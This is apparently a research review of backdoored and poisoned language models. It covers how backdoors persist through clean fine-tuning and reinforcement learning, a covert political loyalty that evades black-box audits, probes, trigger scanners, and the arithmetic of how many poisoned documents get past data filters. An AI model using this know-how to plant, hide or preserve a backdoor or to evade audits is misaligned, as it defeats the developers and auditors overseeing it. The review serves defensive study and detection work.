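Sanderson and colleagues conclude that alignment training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that poisoning both the preference stage and the earlier stage had a stronger effect than poisoning either alone.

This shows that the SFT poison had an effect that a later stage could build on. It doesn't show that a backdoor survives clean alignment training, because these models received none. Their preference stage was also poisoned, and it may have maintained a backdoor that clean training would have erased.

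One of their experiments did follow the order that the claim requires, with poisoned SFT first, then clean DPO, then PPO with a corrupted reward model. The backdoor did not come back in Llama, and results were similar for the largest Qwen model. This fits elimination better than deactivation, but it does not prove removal, because PPO would have had nothing to reinforce if the backdoor was dormant and never produced the payload.

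*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* gives much more direct evidence of suppression, because the backdoor returned after further training on ordinary answers. Sanderson and colleagues report no comparable test.

Research on DPO without backdoors gives their reading some indirect support. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a model trained with DPO to avoid toxic text kept the ability to produce it. Training had made small changes across the model's layers that bypassed the parts of the network that produce toxic text, and the researchers could easily reactivate those parts. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models and found that an explanation based on a few "toxic neurons" was incomplete, so the mechanism is not settled. Neither study involved a trigger, and the ability to write toxic text is much broader than a link between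 one trigger and one payload.

Looking inside a backdoored network gives better evidence. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using a tool-using agent built on Qwen3-8B. After they retrained the agent to behave normally, words associated with the trigger still appeared among the network's intermediate predictions when the trigger was present. In the example they show, the network therefore still recognized the trigger to some extent after the agent had stopped carrying out the payload.

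However, recognizing the trigger does not by itself amount to a dormant backdoor. Before the repair, the agent had also produced similar words in response to a harmless input of the same type as the trigger, and the payload did not follow. The repair also differed from ordinary clean training, because Huang and colleagues planted a second, known backdoor and then used training to remove it.

### Software agents after clean SFT and reinforcement learning

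Some developers build agents on models that another organisation trained, and these models may already contain a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how a developer's clean training affects such a backdoor. They tested Qwen coder models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, using a backdoor that sends private credentials to an outsider. They planted it with 2,345 poisoned examples, each paired with a clean version of the same coding session.

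The clean SFT consisted of 3,000 updates on 5,000 recorded sessions in which an agent had solved a programming task. Reinforcement learning followed, with 150 updates on 1,600 tasks. A model earned full reward for solving a task and partial reward for a fix that resembled the correct one. Neither stage included the trigger.

| Model | Attack success before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
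|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Each rate comes from 100 triggered prompts, so a one-point change during reinforcement learning is one prompt. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in a session, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the smaller models stayed at 0% and 2%. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved what causes such increases and whether they would recur.

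The reinforcement learning results are weak evidence of persistence because this stage changed the models little. Its peak learning rate was one hundredth of the rate for SFT. On a benchmark of 300 programming problems, the share solved rose from 6.7% to 9.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, stayed at 6.7% for the smallest model and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% for the largest.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a customer-service agent. Three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks raised the agent's task completion rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, so the training had an effect, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during training and the reward depended only on task completion, so nothing penalised the payload.

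An attacker would struggle to pass off the largest model in the Zhan experiments as sound. It solved 33.7% of the benchmark problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that a developer would notice by comparing it with the original. It also belongs to a newer Qwen family than the other two models, so the table can't show how model size affects persistence.

### More clean fine-tuning

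Zhan and colleagues continued SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model to see whether the remaining 20% would disappear. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 sessions lowered the rate only to 17%, although by then the model had gone through the sessions nearly ten times. From a version saved near the end of that run, they tried two continuations:

| Data for the continuation | Further updates | Attack success, start → end |
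|---|---|---|
| The same 5,000 sessions | 800 | 17% → 16% |
| 4,871 new sessions | 3,100 | 17% → 2% |

As with pirate SFT, training on something new may disturb a backdoor more, but this comparison can't confirm it because the continuation with new data ran almost four times as long and used sessions in which the agent had failed to solve its task. Zhan and colleagues also did not establish that the model kept its coding ability, and further training on failed attempts might weaken that ability along with the backdoor.

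### How closely the clean data matched the trigger's setting

Similarity between the clean training data and the situations in which the trigger appears can't by itself explain why one backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero while the other still worked on 7% to 20% of prompts. Clean training may work best when the two are similar, but they were similar in both main studies. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor whose trigger appears in harmful requests and then used preference data about harmful requests. Zhan and colleagues drew their poisoned and clean coding sessions from the same collection, though from different tasks.

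A narrower version of the explanation is more promising. The clean preference pairs often included a harmful answer close to the payload, marked as worse. DPO can train against that answer even if the model would rarely write it. The successful coding sessions contained nothing like the payload, so SFT on them could make it less likely only by making other commands more likely.

However, the two studies differ in several other ways that could matter as much.

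| | Sanderson and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Complying with harmful requests | Sending out private credentials |
| Poison count | About 22 or 90 | 2,345 |
| Clean training | DPO or PPO | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
| Attack success before | Over 90% (with 90 examples) | 100% |
| Attack success after | Near 0% | 7% to 20% |

The difference in poison count might be enough on its own, since longer backdoor training generally made the Llama sleeper agents more persistent.

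Other experiments suggest that closely matching the clean data to the poisoned data is not enough to remove a backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored web-browsing agent on clean examples from the same source as the poisoned ones, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The backdoor was strong, though, since poisoned examples had made up 25% of the agent's training data.

A close match may not be necessary either. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, removed the payload from a version of Gemini Nano, a small Google model, by fine-tuning it on clean coding examples. They describe their backdoor as outside the distribution of that clean data, which is debatable because the triggered prompt was a request for code. Their payload also had to include a random string of characters exactly, which makes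 it easier to disrupt than a general behaviour. Still, the disruption was large, with the payload's perplexity rising from about 1 to more than 750 in the models that had reproduced the string perfectly.

The training method may matter more than the data. *A Study of Post-Training for Removing Hidden Objectives* (2026), an ongoing project, taught models to choose whichever answer a cue in the prompt pointed to, then tried to train the behaviour away with five methods. SFT reduced the behaviour by 83% on average, while DPO had almost no effect in eight of nine conditions. All five methods used the same set of questions, so the data's similarity to the trigger's setting can't explain that gap.

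Those results don't carry over directly to the preference-tuning study, where DPO succeeded. The ongoing project's clean-up data paired the cue itself with correct answers, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger could not provide such data. DPO still failed in the ongoing project, so having the right data does not guarantee success.

The amount of clean training is another possible explanation. Clean DPO had almost no effect in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, but the DPO stage was very short. In the Sanderson experiments, one pass through the full preference dataset would take about 2,650 updates, roughly twelve times as many as in that stage, at one tenth of the SFT learning rate.

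The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require an experiment that starts from one backdoored model and varies only the clean data, keeping the method, learning rate and number of updates fixed. The two continuations of the 7-billion-parameter coding model come closest, but both used coding sessions, so they don't show how clean data from an unrelated field would affect the backdoor.

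## A covert political loyalty trained at three poisoning rates

Most of the backdoors discussed so far respond to a fixed string or a simple topic. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested a less predictable one, a covert loyalty to one politician. Their models encourage harmful actions that favour this politician only when a conversation meets certain conditions, and otherwise act as ordinary assistants. The trigger is therefore a kind of situation, and the payload varies between conversations.

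Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 60,237 synthetic conversations. About 65% of these were poisoned, and in the rest the model refused similar requests. All three models had an attack success rate of about 70% on 200 new triggered conversations. The models showed the payload in at most 2.5% of conversations that named the politician but lacked the right conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

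An AI judge counted a conversation as a success if the payload appeared in any turn. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found 45 correct and five false positives, so the published success rates are probably slightly too high.

### Diluting about 48,000 poisoned exposures

To test dilution, Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models with different amounts of ordinary chat data. An exposure is one training pass over one conversation, so a conversation used twice counts as two exposures. The totals in the third column follow from the published rates.

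| Poisoning rate (conversations) | Poisoned exposures | All exposures | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 48,000 | about 384,000 | 61.5% | 54.6% to 68.0% |
| 6.25% | about 48,000 | about 768,000 | 64.5% | 57.7% to 70.8% |
| 3.125% | about 48,000 | about 1,536,000 | 55.5% | 48.6% to 62.2% |

The differences between the rows could be due to chance. The attack success rate is 6 points lower at the lowest poisoning rate than at the highest, but with only 200 test conversations per row, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 4. Each row also describes a single model, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

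The experiment tests the effect of diluting the poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger deliberately kept the poisoned exposures near 48,000 and report no run with fewer. The loyalty survived at a poisoning rate of about 3%, but this doesn't show whether someone who could place only 1,000 poisoned conversations would succeed.

Within that limit, the result agrees with the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. It extends the finding to a more complicated behaviour, but over a fourfold range of dilution rather than a hundredfold one. Heavier dilution may still reduce the attack's success somewhat. The main 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mix that was about 65% poisoned, with roughly 53,000 poisoned exposures based on its published settings, and the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time. That is 14 percentage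 points above the most diluted model. Chance variation in the test conversations is unlikely to explain the gap, but the two training mixes may have differed in other ways.

### Audits by how much the auditor knows

A black-box audit uses only what a model writes. Lamerton and Roger tried five simple techniques: asking the model about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of a supposedly private note, prompting it without the chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They also varied how much the auditor knew. Each percentage below comes from 150 answers, except those in the first row, which combine two levels of knowledge and come from 300.

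| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | 7B, 12.5% poison | 7B, 6.25% poison | 7B, 3.125% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that models can have hidden objectives or loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The trigger conditions, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the trigger conditions | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

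The auditors never detected the loyalty without the politician's name. Knowing the trigger conditions did not help, probably because most of these techniques involve asking the model about a loyalty instead of staging a conversation that would activate it.

An answer counted as a detection only if it revealed the politician, the conditions and the behaviour together. This strict criterion made sense because models under pressure often invent hidden objectives, and hand review rejected 35 of the 106 answers that an automated judge had flagged. But the table omits partial answers, such as the politician's name alone, which a real auditor might follow up.

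Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model and scores them. They ran 20 conversations for each model at each level of auditor knowledge. Until the auditor knew both the politician and the conditions, the loyal models scored almost the same as models without loyalty training. With full knowledge, hand labelling found the loyal behaviour in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 conversations for the three main models, from smallest to largest. However, the smallest model gave similar answers in 14 of 20 conversations before loyalty training, so the audit could not show that its behaviour came from a loyalty.

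### A loyalty that rarely appeared

The three diluted models, from the highest poisoning rate to the lowest, showed the loyalty in 0, 3 and 0 of 20 Petri conversations, even when the auditor knew everything. They had shown it in 55.5% to 64.5% of the written test conversations. If the most diluted model had kept its rate of 55.5%, the chance of no cases in 20 would be about one in ten million. The loyalty evidently did not carry over well to conversations unlike its training data.

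This makes the low detection rates harder to interpret. An auditor can't observe a payload that doesn't appear, so the backdoor may have escaped detection partly because it works poorly in practice. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with better data could close the gap. The loyalty would then appear more often in realistic conversations, which would make it more dangerous but should also make it easier to observe in realistic audits.

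The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* states that people can already train open models to have loyalties that evade black-box audits. The Qwen experiments support this only weakly, because the models that best evaded the audits rarely showed the loyalty even when an auditor knew exactly what to look for.

An auditor who already suspects a particular politician has a better chance. Using the simple techniques with full knowledge, Lamerton and Roger found the loyalty in 18% of answers when they named the right politician and in 4% to 8% when they named one of four others instead. They propose comparing candidates this way but consider a broad search too expensive. Testing 100 politicians under 20 candidate conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 40,000 conversations. A large developer could probably run that many, but the search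 would still fail on a model that rarely shows the loyalty under audit.

Other work suggests that an audit's chances of success depend on the prompts it uses and on how the model was trained. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and built an AI agent to audit them. The agent's most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and the Qwen models learned their loyalty from demonstrations. The benchmark covers hidden behaviours in general, not only those with a trigger.

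Black-box audits can do better when the task is narrow. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) asked backdoored text classifiers to explain each label and scored whether the explanation was grounded in the input. This score beat every detector they compared it with across two 7-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four common kinds of attack. It was less reliable against attacks designed to produce convincing explanations. An auditor has no such label to check when a model expresses a loyalty in free conversation.

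### Rating the training data

The loyalty was easier to detect from the training data than from the models. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each diluted mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The table covers only conversations rated 5. Precision is the share of these that were poisoned, and enrichment is precision divided by the poisoning rate.

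| Poisoning rate (conversations) | Rated 5 | Poisoned | Precision | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 5.7 times |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 9.6 times |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 10.7 times |

As poisoned conversations became rarer, precision fell but enrichment rose. A conversation with the top rating was still far more likely to be poisoned than one chosen at random. The rise in enrichment does not mean that the monitor improved, because the maximum possible enrichment also rose. Precision can't exceed 100%, which limits enrichment to 8 at the highest poisoning rate and 32 at the lowest.

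These counts are too small to support much more. For one poisoned conversation out of three, a 95% interval for precision runs from about 1% to 91%, or an enrichment of 0.3 to 29 times. Recall is equally uncertain. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones on average at the three poisoning rates, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations.

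According to an earlier post about the project, both false alarms at the lowest rate were explicit conversations from the ordinary chat data. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single poisoned example would be enough to start an investigation, because the conversations are too blatant to have an innocent explanation. This seems right for their data, but it depends on the payload being easy to recognise. A loyalty that only slightly biased the model's political advice might look harmless in each conversation.

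### Payload complexity and the examples needed

As a control, Lamerton and Roger trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in the same way to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. The attack success rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. They trained the loyalty on about 60,000 examples, 67 times as many, but its attack success rate was only about 70%. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the payload.

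The control rules out the possibility that the training method was slow to implant any backdoor. But the factor of 67 doesn't measure how many examples the loyalty requires, because a set smaller than the roughly 60,000 used might have produced the same loyalty. The 60,000 also includes the refusals, so only about 39,000 of the conversations were poisoned.

The loyal model and the control differ in their triggers as well as their payloads. To act on the loyalty, a model has to recognise a situation spread over several turns, identify the politician who would benefit and write a suitable answer, whereas the control only has to match one phrase and repeat another. The loyal model may have needed the extra examples to learn when to show the behaviour as much as to learn the behaviour itself.

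The control's errors support the same conclusion. After about 1,000 examples, it gave its fixed reply to 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples. The loyalty models were also highly selective. If the standard is a backdoor that rarely activates when it shouldn't, the loyalty's 60,000 examples are less than four times the control's 16,000.

Some open-ended behaviour takes far fewer examples. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to write negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up. They drew the poisoned examples from a pool of 592. The strongest version of each model did this in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed the person. The payload was not a fixed text, so variety alone does not require tens of thousands of examples. But the behaviour was simpler in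 other ways, because any mention of the person was the trigger and the answer only needed a hostile tone.

Harmfulness does not explain the difference either, since Souly and colleagues used only a few dozen poisoned examples to train Llama to comply with harmful requests. The evidence suggests that more complicated backdoors need more examples, but not how many more. Training the loyalty on several smaller poisoned sets, with the same clean data each time, would show the size at which it begins to fail.

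### Linear probes on the sleeper agents

Lamerton and Roger relied on what the models wrote in all of their audits. They suggest that inspecting a model's internals may work better, and cite earlier research on the sleeper agents. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) used the internals of these models to predict, before a model responded to a prompt, whether it was about to show its payload.

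They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The probe is a direction d among those numbers:

d = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

score(x) = h(x) · d

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations for two sets of short texts with opposite answers, and h(x) is the activation at the end of a new prompt x. In one case each set held only the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one set and "yes" in the other. Neither set contained the trigger or an example of the payload.

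That probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that activates the payload scores higher than a random prompt that does not, so guessing would give 50%. The method produced no such separation in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. Similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents.

One of Anthropic's own checks suggests that the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. An active trigger was so prominent in the activations that even a lucky random direction could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might result from how it had inserted the backdoors. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, likewise suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. They studied deception in general, not backdoors, and tested whether probes trained on simple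 examples carry over to more realistic settings.

A probe of this kind is also better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it beforehand. It scores the prompts the model receives, so it can't detect the backdoor if an auditor never sends the trigger. The probes in the later *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) needed even more information, because they were trained on labelled examples of clean and triggered inputs, which an auditor seldom has. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that probes remain useful for detection but can't show what causes a behaviour.

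Research on the harmless language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models shows why detectors can miss a trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the triggers use components the models already have for producing the target language, so a search for abnormal components might find none. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's usual representation of language, so a search for language features in the middle of the network could also miss it. Even detecting a trigger may not help repair the model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features revealed the trigger, but altering them gave little control over the behaviour.

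### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

A different approach tries to recover the trigger from the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), presents a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or payload. The scanner relies on the observation that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned examples.

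The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 continuations under different settings. Some of these reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The program then collects strings that recur in the samples and tests each as a possible trigger. One of its three tests measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt:

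A = (1/(m·k)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

where m is the number of tokens in the prompt, k the number in the candidate, and aᵢⱼ the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j. A low value is suspicious, because these models process a real trigger almost independently of the prompt. The other tests check whether the candidate makes the output more predictable and whether it changes the output sharply.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial versions often activated the backdoor, and in one very small model a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. How often partial triggers worked varied between models, and clean training can make them less effective, as it did in the Pythia experiments.

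According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample for judging false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. The political loyalty has no fixed response and no fixed string for the scanner to recover.

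Hughes and colleagues assume a different defender, who knows which behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models and inserted candidate triggers, about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, into test prompts. When they ranked the candidates by attack success rate, the real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger, and instead produced strings that broke the model's safety training in general.

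The look-up is less powerful than it appears from those numbers. The researchers always included the real trigger in the list, and nobody can list every phrase or situation that could be a trigger. The look-up also failed when other strings worked as well as the trigger. For example, 97% of random candidates made one safety classifier label harmful requests as safe, so a high score there was no evidence of a planted trigger.

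Researchers disagree about whether a defender can detect a backdoor without knowing its payload. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that this is impossible for any backdoor worth worrying about, because ordinary models respond to many particular phrases in harmless ways, such as switching to Spanish on request. The Microsoft results are a counterexample for fixed payloads. The argument is stronger for open-ended payloads, because a detector can find that a model behaves differently in some situation without showing that anyone planted the difference.

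### Looking near a trigger that depends on meaning

The method that best fits the political loyalty does not search for an exact trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then score new prompts by how far the two models differ:

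s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x)))

Here hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way you would not predict from its ordinary behaviour.

Prompts that only resemble the trigger can also score high. One test model had a backdoor that activated when a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups, although the topic alone did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could have started from that group.

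The test most similar to the political loyalty used a backdoor that showed a political slant only when two conditions were both met. The ranking was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant groups were near the top. For the ten highest-ranked groups, the score was 0.32, well above the 0.02 for a random order but below the 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor, which had a simpler trigger.

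Haselhorst and colleagues had placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, so an auditor who knew nothing about the triggers might do worse. The method also needs a suitable clean model, does little to locate an arbitrary string, and produces a ranking that a person still has to interpret. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The Microsoft scanner requires memorised poison, but when the researchers looked for it in one of their own models, they found only weak evidence of it.

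Researchers have begun to study secret loyalties directly. 2vane's *LoyalLens* offers a tool that compares a loyal model's activations with those of a matched control, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model may not have such a control. The work that *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists as still to be done includes testing existing defences and finding out whether anyone can build a broader loyalty, in which the model itself judges when and how to act.

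## Finding poisoned examples when they are rare

The monitor that rated training data for the political loyalty found some of the poison in every sample, but poison made up at least 3% of that data. In the earlier example of 250 poisoned documents in Olmo 3's final pretraining mix, the rate was only about one in 15 million. Detection also depends on how many examples a developer inspects, what the detector looks for and how many false alarms the developer can tolerate, so there is no single poisoning rate at which it fails.

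### How many examples to inspect

Suppose that a share p of the examples is poisoned and a developer draws n of them at random. Each draw misses the poison with probability 1 − p, so

P(at least one poisoned example) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of examples is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A sample of about 3/p therefore has a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. That is 96 examples at a poisoning rate of 3.125%, 3,000 at 0.1% and 3 million at one in a million. If 250 documents in the Olmo 3 mix were poisoned, the sample would need to be about 46 million documents.

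These numbers hold only if the reader recognises every poisoned example they see. A reader who recognises only one in ten needs a sample ten times as large, and a reader who recognises none will not find the poison in a sample of any size.

### False alarms

Nobody can read 3 million documents by hand, but a program can score them all. Its usefulness then depends on its recall, r, which is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false alarm rate, f, which is the share of clean examples it flags. The share of its flags that are poisoned is

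precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The table applies this to an invented detector with 90% recall and 1% false alarms, which scores one million examples.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.125% | 28,125 | about 9,700 | about 74% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| One in a million | 0.9 on average | about 10,000 | about 0.009% |

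The detector is equally good in all three rows, and only the number of clean examples per poisoned one changes. At the lowest poisoning rate, it would need a false alarm rate below one in a million to reach even 50% precision.

Low precision is not a problem if the developer simply deletes everything flagged. This removes 90% of the poison and only 1% of the clean data, far less than ordinary quality filters discard. But if people have to read every flagged example, or the developer wants to know whether an attack took place, thousands of false alarms for each poisoned example make the detector almost useless.

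Running a second detector on the flagged examples can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, precision at a poisoning rate of 0.1% would rise from 8% to 89%, while recall would fall to 81%. At one in a million, precision would still be under 1%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since two detectors that react to unusual text will tend to flag the same harmless examples.

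Detectors flag clean examples even in datasets that contain no poison. The filter in *TraceGuard* (2026), designed for image-caption pairs, removed 5% of one such dataset.

### One hundred poisoned examples among 5,140

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested detectors on maths questions and answers like those a developer might collect from users. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 2%. The poison made the finished model more likely to repeat questions that other people had contributed. This behaviour had no secret trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor.

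Three programs each searched for unusual text in the questions alone, the answers alone and the complete question-answer pairs. In a tenth set-up, a language model judged the quality and safety of each pair. Five of the ten set-ups found no poisoned examples. The best one, which looked only at the answers, reached an F1 score of 0.378.

F1 combines precision, P, and recall, R, into one number between 0 and 1:

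F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A program that flagged every example would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 2% and its F1 about 0.04. The best set-up had a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%.

The poisoned examples were hard to detect because they were well-written and on topic, which left programs that look for unusual text with little to detect. Rarity does not explain these results, since at a rate of 2%, about 150 random examples would be enough for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. Furukawa and Oprea also gave the three programs an advantage that a real developer would lack by setting them to flag 2% of the data, which matched the true poisoning rate.

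Removing the examples the best set-up found would probably not have protected the model, because about 60 poisoned examples would have remained. In the same study, 50 were enough to raise the share of one model's training questions that an outsider could recover almost word for word, from 2.38% to 8.84%.

F1 also depends on the poisoning rate, because precision does. The hypothetical detector in the table would score 0.81, 0.15 and 0.0002 at the three poisoning rates, although its error rates stay the same. Readers therefore can't use F1 to compare detectors from studies with different poisoning rates.

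### Detectors that need a certain poisoning rate

The poisoning rate also affects how well some detectors can separate poisoned from clean examples. Methods that compare examples with one another may need enough poisoned ones to form a recognisable group. The detector for image classifiers in *PiDAn* (2022) worked when the rate exceeded 10% but missed the poison at 5%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that earlier studies of image classifiers reported much higher detection rates partly because they used much higher poisoning rates. Several methods also require the defender to state an upper limit on the poisoning rate, according to *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), but defenders seldom know one.

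Other detectors work better when poison is rare. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested methods that look for isolated examples in sets of images and captions. Two were fairly stable at poisoning rates up to 5%. A third worked at low rates, but at 10% it ranked every poisoned example as less suspicious than the clean ones, probably because poisoned examples resemble one another and no longer look isolated when there are many of them.

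A method that scores each example separately should avoid both problems. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, built one for fine-tuning language models. For each example, they compute the gradient at the model's output layer and measure how evenly its strength is spread over its 16 main directions:

H = −(1/ln 16) · Σ sⱼ · ln sⱼ

where sⱼ is the share of the strength in direction j. H is near 0 if one direction dominates and near 1 if all are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to have higher values. The researchers think this is because such an example has to teach the model the link between trigger and payload as well as the ordinary task.

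They report that the method works at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. At 10%, it flagged every poisoned example, and models trained on the remaining data never produced the payload. However, its F1 on one question-and-answer dataset was only 0.70 to 0.73, which implies it also flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples. If the error rates stayed the same at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only about 1% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. The payload was also easy to spot, since every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a link.

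Zhao and colleagues also tested an older clustering method on the same dataset. It flagged no clean examples but missed about a tenth of the poisoned ones. Models trained on the data it filtered never produced the payload either, so the remaining poisoned examples were too few to create a working backdoor.

### How much recall a filter needs

In pretraining, the number of poisoned documents that remain after filtering could easily be large enough. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a filter would need extraordinary accuracy because a few hundred documents can create a backdoor. If k documents are enough and the filter catches a share r of them, an attacker has to supply

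N = k / (1 − r)

documents for k to get through. With k = 250, that is 2,500 documents at 90% recall, 25,000 at 99% and 250,000 at 99.9%.

They apply this to an imagined model trained on 100 trillion tokens. At 99.9% recall, the attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the data. The calculation uses an average of 1,150 tokens per document, but Souly and colleagues give 1,680 for the documents in their experiment. At that length, the attacker would need 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. The number of documents is the same either way, so the difference does not affect the argument.

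The arithmetic is right, but even a tiny share of the corpus may be hard to supply. To get 250 documents past a filter with 99.9% recall, an attacker would have to place about 250,000, and more if ordinary quality filters also removed some. That much material might be easier to trace to its source. The filter would therefore be a serious obstacle, even though it could not guarantee safety. The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would still be enough with nearly 400 times as much data as in the largest run that tested this.

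A more worrying assumption is that the filter misses poison at random. A filter may catch nearly all poison of one kind and none of another, in which case 250 documents of the second kind would be enough. A developer can learn little about this by measuring recall on known attacks. The calculation also assumes no false alarms, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. One of the open problems they list is building filters that can handle trillions of tokens without discarding too much good text.

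### Text with no sign of the trait

All of this assumes that poisoned examples have some detectable feature. But in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to it. Typically, a "teacher" model with the trait generates the text, and researchers then train a "student" from the same base model on it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original demonstration, in which students learned from number sequences generated by a teacher with a preference for owls. The students then named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

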